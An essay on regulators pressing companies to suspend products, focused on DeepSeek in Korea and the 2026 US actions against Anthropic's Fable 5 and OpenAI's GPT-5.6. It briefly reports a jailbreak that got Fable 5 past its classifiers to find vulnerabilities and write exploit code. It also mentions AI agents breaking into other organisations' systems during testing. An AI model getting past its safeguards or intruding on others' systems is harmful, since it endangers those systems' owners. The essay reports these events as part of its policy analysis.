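# Negotiated self-suspension as an enforcement tool for AI developers

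## How a regulator gets a company to suspend itself

In negotiated self-suspension, a company stops a product or activity itself after a regulator presses it to, without a formal order. Regulators of personal data, app platforms and financial firms all use this enforcement method. The regulator finds a problem, tells the company, and asks it to suspend the product or activity while fixing the problem. The regulator usually has a *reserve power*, meaning a formal power it could use if the company refused.

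The method matters for AI because of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If a government wanted one of them to halt a dangerous model within days, asking might be its quickest option, or its only one. It is uncertain whether asking would work, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of product.

### What counts as a negotiated self-suspension

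A *formal order* is a decision, made under a legal power, that a company must obey or face a penalty. An *informal request* creates no legal duty, so refusing one is not itself an offence, though the company may still be breaking some other rule. Japan and South Korea call such requests *administrative guidance* and regulate them by statute. Critics of government pressure use a harsher word, *jawboning*, for pushing private parties to do what the government has not ordered or could not lawfully order.

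From the outside, a negotiated suspension looks the same as a pause that a company starts on its own, such as delaying a model because its own tests went badly. The two differ in cause, which can be hard to establish. Both sides have reasons to present a suspension under pressure as the company's own idea, since the company then looks responsible and the regulator has no order to defend.

General voluntary pledges resemble negotiated self-suspension even less. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Such a pledge covers future conduct in general and doesn't suspend a particular product on a particular date. No regulator is ready to act if a company breaks it.

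### From request to order

Between a request and an order lie two instruments that turn a company's consent into something a regulator can enforce.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Nobody | No penalty for the refusal itself; the regulator can fall back on its reserve power |
| Undertaking: the company's formal promise to a regulator or court | The company, through its own promise | If a court holds the promise, proceedings for contempt; if a regulator holds it, whatever the statute provides, which may be no more than a reopened case |
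| Binding commitment: an offer from the company that the regulator turns into a legal duty by decision | The company, through the regulator's decision | A penalty for breaching the decision, usually without a fresh dispute over the original conduct |
| Formal order | The company, whether or not it agrees | The penalty that the statute sets; the company can normally challenge the order in court |

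Some instruments are hard to classify under this scheme. In UK financial regulation, a firm can apply for a restriction on its own business, called a *voluntary requirement*, which binds it just as an imposed one would. The US Commerce Department can tell a single exporter in an "is informed" letter that a named item now needs a licence, and the letter has the effect of an order. South Korea's privacy law also contains a hybrid, which played a part in the clearest AI case so far.

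### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. By the fourth week of January, about 1.2 million people there were using it on their phones, according to a market estimate in the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). On 31 January the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent DeepSeek's headquarters an official inquiry about how it collected and processed personal data, and began its own technical analysis. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of regulators' reactions to the company worldwide, reports that the PIPC had to contact DeepSeek by email because it had no representative in the country.

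DeepSeek responded by appointing a Korean law firm as its agent on 10 February and conceding that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched. The PIPC had meanwhile found gaps in the privacy policy and a flow of user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to the regulator's account in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), the PIPC concluded that making the service comply with the law would take considerable time, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend first and fix the problems afterwards. DeepSeek accepted, and its app left the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, fifteen days after the inquiry. The PIPC announced the suspension the following Monday.

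The suspension was narrow. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, the web service stayed open, and Korean users with foreign app-store accounts could still download the app. The PIPC merely advised users not to enter personal information. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that the company had no suitable way to deal with installed copies and that blocking was difficult given the nature of the internet, as Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed*. I find this explanation only partly convincing. A company that runs a chatbot's servers can usually refuse connections from one country, so the web service probably stayed open partly because of what was feasible and partly because the regulator chose not to ask for more.

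The PIPC said it asked DeepSeek to suspend itself, rather than ordering it to, because it was still investigating whether DeepSeek did any harm and "a full-scale ban could be controversial before its liability is officially determined", according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025). Article 64(1) of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, also lets the PIPC order a temporary halt to data processing only against "a person who violates this Act". In mid-February the PIPC had suspicions and some technical findings but had not yet formally decided that DeepSeek had broken the law, and the request let it act in the meantime.

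With downloads stopped, the PIPC carried out what Korean law calls a preliminary fact-finding inspection, and DeepSeek made changes as it went along. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) dates several of them. On 17 March the company gave users a way to keep their inputs out of AI training. On 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy. By 10 April it had stopped sending the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. (One Korean report puts that last change a month earlier.)

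The suspension had no fixed end date, and officials differed on who would set one. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, said on 27 March that both sides would have to agree that preparations were sufficient, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su … "DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws"* (2025). Four weeks later Nam told reporters that the company could make its own decision. He added that the suspension had not resulted from any "disposition" by the PIPC, the Korean term for a formal administrative act, and that DeepSeek had seen its own shortcomings and stopped voluntarily. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* records both remarks. Nam's account is legally correct but omits the recommendation that the PIPC had announced in February.

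The PIPC's commissioners adopted the findings on 23 April and published them the next day. DeepSeek's app returned to the stores on 28 April (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025), after a 72-day suspension. By then the company had given formal notice that it accepted the PIPC's recommendations (Lee, *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, 2025). Its new privacy policy had a section for Korea, listed four overseas recipients of user data (three in China, one in the United States) and told users that they could refuse the transfer. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial, and at least one of the PIPC's demands was still open when downloads resumed.

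Observers have described the episode in conflicting ways. Lee called it a "self-imposed suspension", while Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025), an entry in a database of technology regulation, describes it as an order. Anyone who uses such databases to count bans and voluntary pauses will misclassify some of them.

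### When an accepted recommendation becomes an order

The PIPC's April decision contained two kinds of recommendation. The *correction* recommendations, for clear violations, were that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. The *improvement* recommendations, for matters where the PIPC saw a need for change but no clear breach, included strengthening security across DeepSeek's systems and checking for children's data.

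Only a correction recommendation can become an order. Under Article 63-2 of the Act, a company has ten days to say whether it accepts one. If it accepts, the law treats it as having received a corrective order under Article 64(1), and disobeying that order carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $22,000). If it refuses, the PIPC may send officials to inspect its premises. Lee (2025) notes in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* that the regulator also said in April that it might open a formal investigation if DeepSeek refused. DeepSeek's consent put it under a legal duty on the correction points from late April without a contested ruling, with a report due within 60 days.

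Article 63-2 did not cover the February recommendation to suspend, because it applies only to a correction scheme that follows a violation found in an inspection, and the inspection had not yet produced any findings. The nearest provision is Article 61(2), under which the PIPC may advise a company to improve its handling of data and the company must make "sincere efforts" to comply and report the results. The Act sets no administrative fine for ignoring such advice. If DeepSeek had put its app back in the stores in March, it would very likely not have breached any order. So in the model case of a negotiated suspension, the suspension itself never became binding, although some of the terms on which the company operated afterwards did.

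The threat of a surcharge probably influenced DeepSeek more than the 30 million won fine did. For substantive violations, including unlawful transfers abroad, the Act allowed surcharges of up to 3% of total sales, and the PIPC must consider a company's cooperation when setting the amount. MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026) describes a later revision, in force since September 2026, that allows penalties of up to 10% of total revenue where a data breach follows a company's failure to obey a corrective order. If the revision left Article 63-2 unchanged, a company that accepts a recommendation and then neglects it now risks a much larger penalty.

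The size of the possible fine cannot fully explain why DeepSeek complied in Korea. A similar request failed in Germany, even though EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the Korean maximum at the time. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek to voluntarily remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or bring the transfers into line with EU law. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies had to review the app but did not have to remove it, and they left it up.

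Christakis and Raj put the contrast down to enforcement leverage, mechanisms for holding the company to account, and the pull of the market. The PIPC had a reputation for using its powers: in January 2025 it had ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, an episode that IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* singles out as its most striking step. DeepSeek had also told the PIPC that it considered the Korean market important. Two cases cannot settle which of these counted for more. They do suggest that a reserve power helps only where the company expects the regulator to use it and has something to lose in that country. (DeepSeek had also withdrawn its app from Italian stores in late January, while denying that EU law applied to it, a day before Italy's regulator issued a formal order.)

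### What a frontier developer could pause

DeepSeek stopped new downloads of one app in one country. A frontier developer has more activities to suspend, and outsiders can observe some of them far more easily than others.

A *release pause* halts outside access to a model, whether through an app, a website or the programming interface that lets other companies build on it. This is the easy kind of pause to check. Anyone in Seoul could search the app store on 16 February and find DeepSeek missing. But a release pause cannot recall copies that have already been released. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to download and run on their own machines, and removing the chatbot from the app stores did not affect those copies.

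An *internal-use pause* stops a developer from using its own model. Developers use models internally, often before releasing them, to write software, run experiments and test other models. A company could fully comply with a release pause and still do all of this. Customers would not notice an internal-use pause, and the evidence that staff had stopped using the model would be in access logs that the company itself keeps.

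A *training pause* halts the computation that creates a model or improves an existing one. Training uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and often continues in further rounds after the first release. An outsider may be able to see that a data centre is using a lot of electricity, but the same chips can also run models for customers, so power use alone does not show whether training has stopped. A regulator needs the company's records, or its own inspectors or instruments inside the data centre, to confirm that.

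The PIPC ran into a small version of this problem. It could confirm that the app had left the stores and read the new privacy policy, but it could not see whether the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted. On the day downloads resumed, an official told Asia Business Daily that the PIPC could confirm the deletion only after it received the relevant materials.

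## What happened in June 2026, when one AI lab was ordered to stop and another was asked

Sixteen months after DeepSeek's app left the Korean stores, the US government restricted the newest models of two American frontier developers within two weeks of each other. It formally ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop on 12 June 2026. Later that month it made an informal request to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and OpenAI agreed. The two companies are direct rivals, and officials had much the same worry about both, that their models were too good at breaking into computer systems. The two episodes are probably the closest available comparison between ordering a frontier developer to stop and asking it to.

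### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Several news reports wrongly said the 30 days came before the public release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. An earlier draft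 of the order set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until March, praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new regime of that kind, California Insider reported. That slightly overstates the restriction, because Section 3(c) limits only what agencies may build under that section, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers in place. Those included the Commerce Department's power under a separate body of law to require export licences, which nobody had ever used on an AI model. The voluntary process for companies did not exist yet.

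### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations for defending their own systems. Fable 5 was for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

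That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. On Friday officials demanded that Anthropic act, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

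Accounts differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, three less capable models, two of them from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, but Sacks wrote that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has not published an analysis, so the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a reassuring one.

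### Had Anthropic already refused a request?

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in the Miami Herald). He said the government had then issued the order "reluctantly" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). An unnamed official told Axios that colleagues had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to get the company to pull the model. A second source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

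A source at Anthropic described the day differently to Axios, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source also said that the ultimatum came without warning. Anthropic mentions neither the call nor the deadline in its two public statements. It wrote on the Friday evening that the government had given it "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, so officials had described the problem to some extent by then, though possibly only after the deadline.

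Both accounts agree that officials told Anthropic to take Fable 5 down before the letter arrived, and that it did not. Sacks says the company "refused", while Anthropic's side says its executives argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Since Fable 5 stayed on sale while they argued, Anthropic had in effect declined. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so it is impossible to say whether the talks began at 1 p.m. or had already lasted for hours.

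It is unclear how real the choice was. Anthropic later fixed the jailbreak by training a new classifier, as part of more than two weeks' work with the government. Within 90 minutes, it could only have withdrawn the models. Some officials had also wanted controls before anyone knew of the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after officials learned that Anthropic had given access to an earlier version of Mythos to about 50 organisations that they had not approved. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of links to China.

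A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that in that earlier dispute, several weeks before, the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Cutting off one customer is far easier than withdrawing a flagship product in its first week.

### What the letter required, and on what authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally sets licence requirements through published rules. BIS sends an "is informed" letter privately, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China,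 often as a first step towards a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that no interagency review had preceded Lutnick's letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence and warned of criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

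He did cite legal authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

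Neither ground fits easily. People who use Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but they never receive the model. BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that this kind of remote access to software is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power. The second ground is also tied to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries.

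One possible answer for Commerce is *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so that access leaks some of the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public. He called the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review piece responds that Lutnick's letter was aimed at the models and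 did not mention individual outputs.

Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot and wanted to be sure of complying. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so a Canadian engineer working in Seattle without permanent residence falls under the same bar as one in Toronto. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a total shutdown may have served a political purpose as well.

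The bar also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the order went further than a release pause by limiting who inside the company could use the models. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The talks had ended without agreement by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

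Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed barred. In the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but he gave no details. He also reserved the right to change both the licence requirements and the list. The more dangerous version of the model came back first because it had few users and the government could approve them by name.

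Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

By then Anthropic had made several promises and one technical change, the new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 hands blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the ones in place on the day of the order, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

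Anthropic published four promises on 30 June. It would give designated officials early access to the safeguards and models themselves when those models significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing. It would set up teams for joint research and reserve computing power for government testing. And it would work with officials and other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

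It isn't clear that these measures were a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The timing and the sentence in Lutnick's second letter suggest that they helped. None of them is binding or carries a penalty, so if Anthropic broke one, the government's remedy would be to send another letter.

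### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

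Unlike either office, Lutnick's department issues export licences. On Wednesday 24 June he discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, a Decoder article that draws on reporting by The Information, says OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick rang to warn it against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Fable 5 was still offline that day under Lutnick's letter.

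Altman told his staff that week that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI launched the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on Friday 26 June. In public, the company used softer language, saying it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it submitted names and officials gave feedback. If customers needed a favourable answer to get access, Altman and the company were describing mostly the same process.

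OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Its launch post said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company had accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI was following a request, not a binding order, and asked the company why it had complied, but got no answer. OpenAI also maintained that the strongest version, Sol, fell short of the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

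*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a general release of GPT-5.6 after further testing and talks. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Since the public had not yet had access, OpenAI postponed a launch rather than suspending a product. The case still belongs with negotiated self-suspension because OpenAI held back most of the launch under official pressure, without an order.

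### The two cases side by side

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Less than a day. An official describes hours of talks; a company source describes a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline. The letter came at 5:21 p.m. | About a month of previews, though OpenAI did not expect terms this strict |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and a rule on military-intelligence users, both applied in a new way | The government cited none; the voluntary framework did not exist yet |
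| Published reasons | None from Commerce; Sacks described a jailbreak on X | No formal statement of reasons; an unnamed source spoke of "Mythos-like" capability |
| Scope | Foreign nationals everywhere, including staff; in practice every customer | Every customer except about 20 approved companies; no reported limit on OpenAI's own use |
| Duration | Fable 5: 19 days. Mythos 5: 14 days until approval for listed organisations | 13 days from preview to general release |
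| Route of appeal | A licence application, or a lawsuit such as the one a customer filed | None beyond further talks |

The government did not publish an explanation that an outsider could check for either the order or the request. But the order was a signed text with legal citations, which lawyers could criticise within days and a customer could challenge in court. OpenAI's customers had no comparable document to challenge. Critics, including Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the combined result an informal licensing regime.

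These cases cannot show that asking works on frontier developers, because OpenAI knew about the order to Anthropic when it received its request. The day after Fable 5 went offline, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House". Kessler made a similar point in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

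A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic pulled its models, which suggests that part of its cooperation was not a response to the order. But OpenAI had thought only that it might need to stagger the launch. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, a condition it accepted after 12 June.

The companies also differed in ways unrelated to whether they were ordered or asked. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale, while OpenAI only had to wait. Anthropic was in court against the administration, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump, and Amodei sat across the table. OpenAI had weeks to settle terms, while Anthropic, according to its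 own side, had an hour and a half to accept them.

Still, the government had never used its export powers on a model when it pressed a developer to withdraw one entirely, and the developer declined. Two weeks after it used them, it asked another developer to hold back most of a launch, and that developer agreed. This order of events suggests that the possibility of an export order was the main reason the second developer agreed, but with only two cases, the history between Anthropic and the administration explains the pattern about as well.

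### The framework since August

OpenAI had accepted its limits as a stopgap until the framework promised on 2 June was ready. Two days after the 1 August deadline, an official said the framework had been finished on time but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

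Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's leaked contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. It is unclear from the leak whether this means the developer's own employees. If it does, a review would also partly pause the developer's internal use of the model.

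Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions of their models as close to public release as possible. In the weeks before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. A review just before release may come too late to prevent such break-ins.

No single agency is in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross shares the lead with Bessent and Lutnick, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business-news report. Lutnick's warning to Altman in June was about a developer that had talked to some offices and not to others. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used to assess models and what had justified the controls on Anthropic. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains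 hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

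## The case for asking first

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without being ordered to, and some scholars of regulation would say officials were right to start by asking. Their case rests largely on two works from before the AI boom. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2011 that requests backed by a threat suit industries so new that nobody can write good rules for them yet. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that persuasion works on companies as long as the regulator can also punish them.

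### Threats for industries that nobody understands yet

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, called the use of threats instead of law "a useful choice - not simply a procedural end run". He limited the claim to industries in "high uncertainty", such as those with a newly invented technology or business model. He thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled industries. His "threats" were warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an agency indicates that it may act. That definition covers most informal requests backed by a reserve power.

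Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, attacks Wu's essay but quotes its reasoning at length. Wu argued that without threats, an agency facing a new technology can only make law or do nothing. If it makes law early, it bases rules that may last for decades on poorly understood facts, and litigation keeps everyone uncertain. If it does nothing, companies set the industry's practices without public input. A threat lets the agency state what it wants now and change its mind later, and Wu considered this "speed and flexibility" its greatest advantage. He also thought a private warning suited an agency that did not yet know whether it had a case, because it could "simply put a stop to the activity in question". South Korea's privacy regulator was in roughly that position in February 2025, when it suspected DeepSeek of breaking the law but had not made a finding.

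One of Wu's own examples is awkward for his argument. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", although no FCC rule required it. When a small telephone company called Madison River allegedly blocked internet calls, the FCC opened an investigation, and in less than a month the company settled and paid $15,000. Brito points out that courts later held repeatedly that the FCC had no authority to impose such rules, so Madison River had probably given in to a power the FCC did not have. Brito takes this as proof that threats escape the law. The case also suggests that a company's decision depends on what it believes about the regulator's powers at the time, even if a court rules otherwise years later.

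Brito's main reply to Wu is that the choice between making law and doing nothing is a false one, since an agency can open an inquiry or use emergency rulemaking. This works well against threats meant to steer an industry over several years. It is less convincing when a product is already on sale and may be doing harm, because an inquiry protects nobody while it runs. He is on firmer ground when he says that a regulator who knows too little to write a rule also knows too little to make a sound threat. Wu's answer was that an agency can usually retract a threat that proves unnecessary, but, as Brito notes, he gave no evidence that agencies do. (Other critics add that early threats can harden into weak permanent policy.)

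### Persuasion with sanctions above it

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote after a long debate over whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment. They proposed that regulators play *tit for tat*, a strategy from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to enforcement. The regulator cooperates with a company for as long as the company cooperates, punishes it for cheating, and forgives it once it complies again.

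They arranged the regulator's tools in an *enforcement pyramid*. Persuasion, the tool used most, forms the wide base. In their example, a company that keeps resisting faces first a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or loss of its licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite writes that signalling the capacity to escalate "motivates cooperative problem solving at the base of the pyramid".

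The middle steps matter as well as the top one. A regulator whose only power is to revoke a licence often cannot use it, because the public would consider revocation far too harsh for most offences. Companies know this and take the threat less seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite compared such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional army.

Another argument for asking first, apart from saving time, is that an order given too early can use up goodwill the regulator will need later. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. They said they did it because it was the law, or because they agreed with the inspector. Managers whom inspectors treated as cheats tended to resent it and resist.

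The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than its fame suggests. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that some, including the central bank and the drug safety regulators, had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but its data could not show whether these agencies got better results. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) observes that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out and suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed their professional autonomy.

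Negotiated self-suspension also doesn't fit the theory neatly. Ayres and Braithwaite put a shutdown near the top of their pyramid, but a regulator who asks a company to suspend its product seeks the same result using only the persuasive tools at the base. A nursing home can change its routines and stay open, but a company that stops selling its main product loses the income, so the regulator needs correspondingly more power behind the request.

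### Why a company agrees

The company's choice can be written as a comparison. It should agree to pause, if it cares only about money, when

*C* < *p* × *K* + *R*

*C* is the cost of pausing now, mostly lost sales. *p* is the company's estimate of how much refusing raises the probability of an order. *K* is what the order would cost the company, including penalties and the sales lost once it takes effect. *R* is the cost of refusing even if no order follows, namely bad publicity and a damaged relationship with the regulator.

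As an invented example, suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a week and a regulator asks for a six-week pause, so *C* is $60 million. An order would keep the model off the market for 16 weeks and bring $20 million in penalties and legal fees, so *K* is $180 million. The developer puts *p* at 50% and *R* at $15 million. The expected cost of refusing, *pK* + *R*, is $105 million, which is more than *C*, so the developer agrees. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

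| Situation | *C* ($m) | *p* | *K* ($m) | *R* ($m) | Expected cost of refusing ($m) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, fast reserve power | 60 | 50% | 180 | 15 | 105 | Agree |
| Weak power: a court would probably block the order | 60 | 10% | 180 | 15 | 33 | Refuse |
| Slow power: the order would take a year | 60 | 50% | 40 | 15 | 35 | Refuse |
| Slow power, but the company badly needs the regulator's goodwill | 60 | 50% | 40 | 50 | 70 | Agree |
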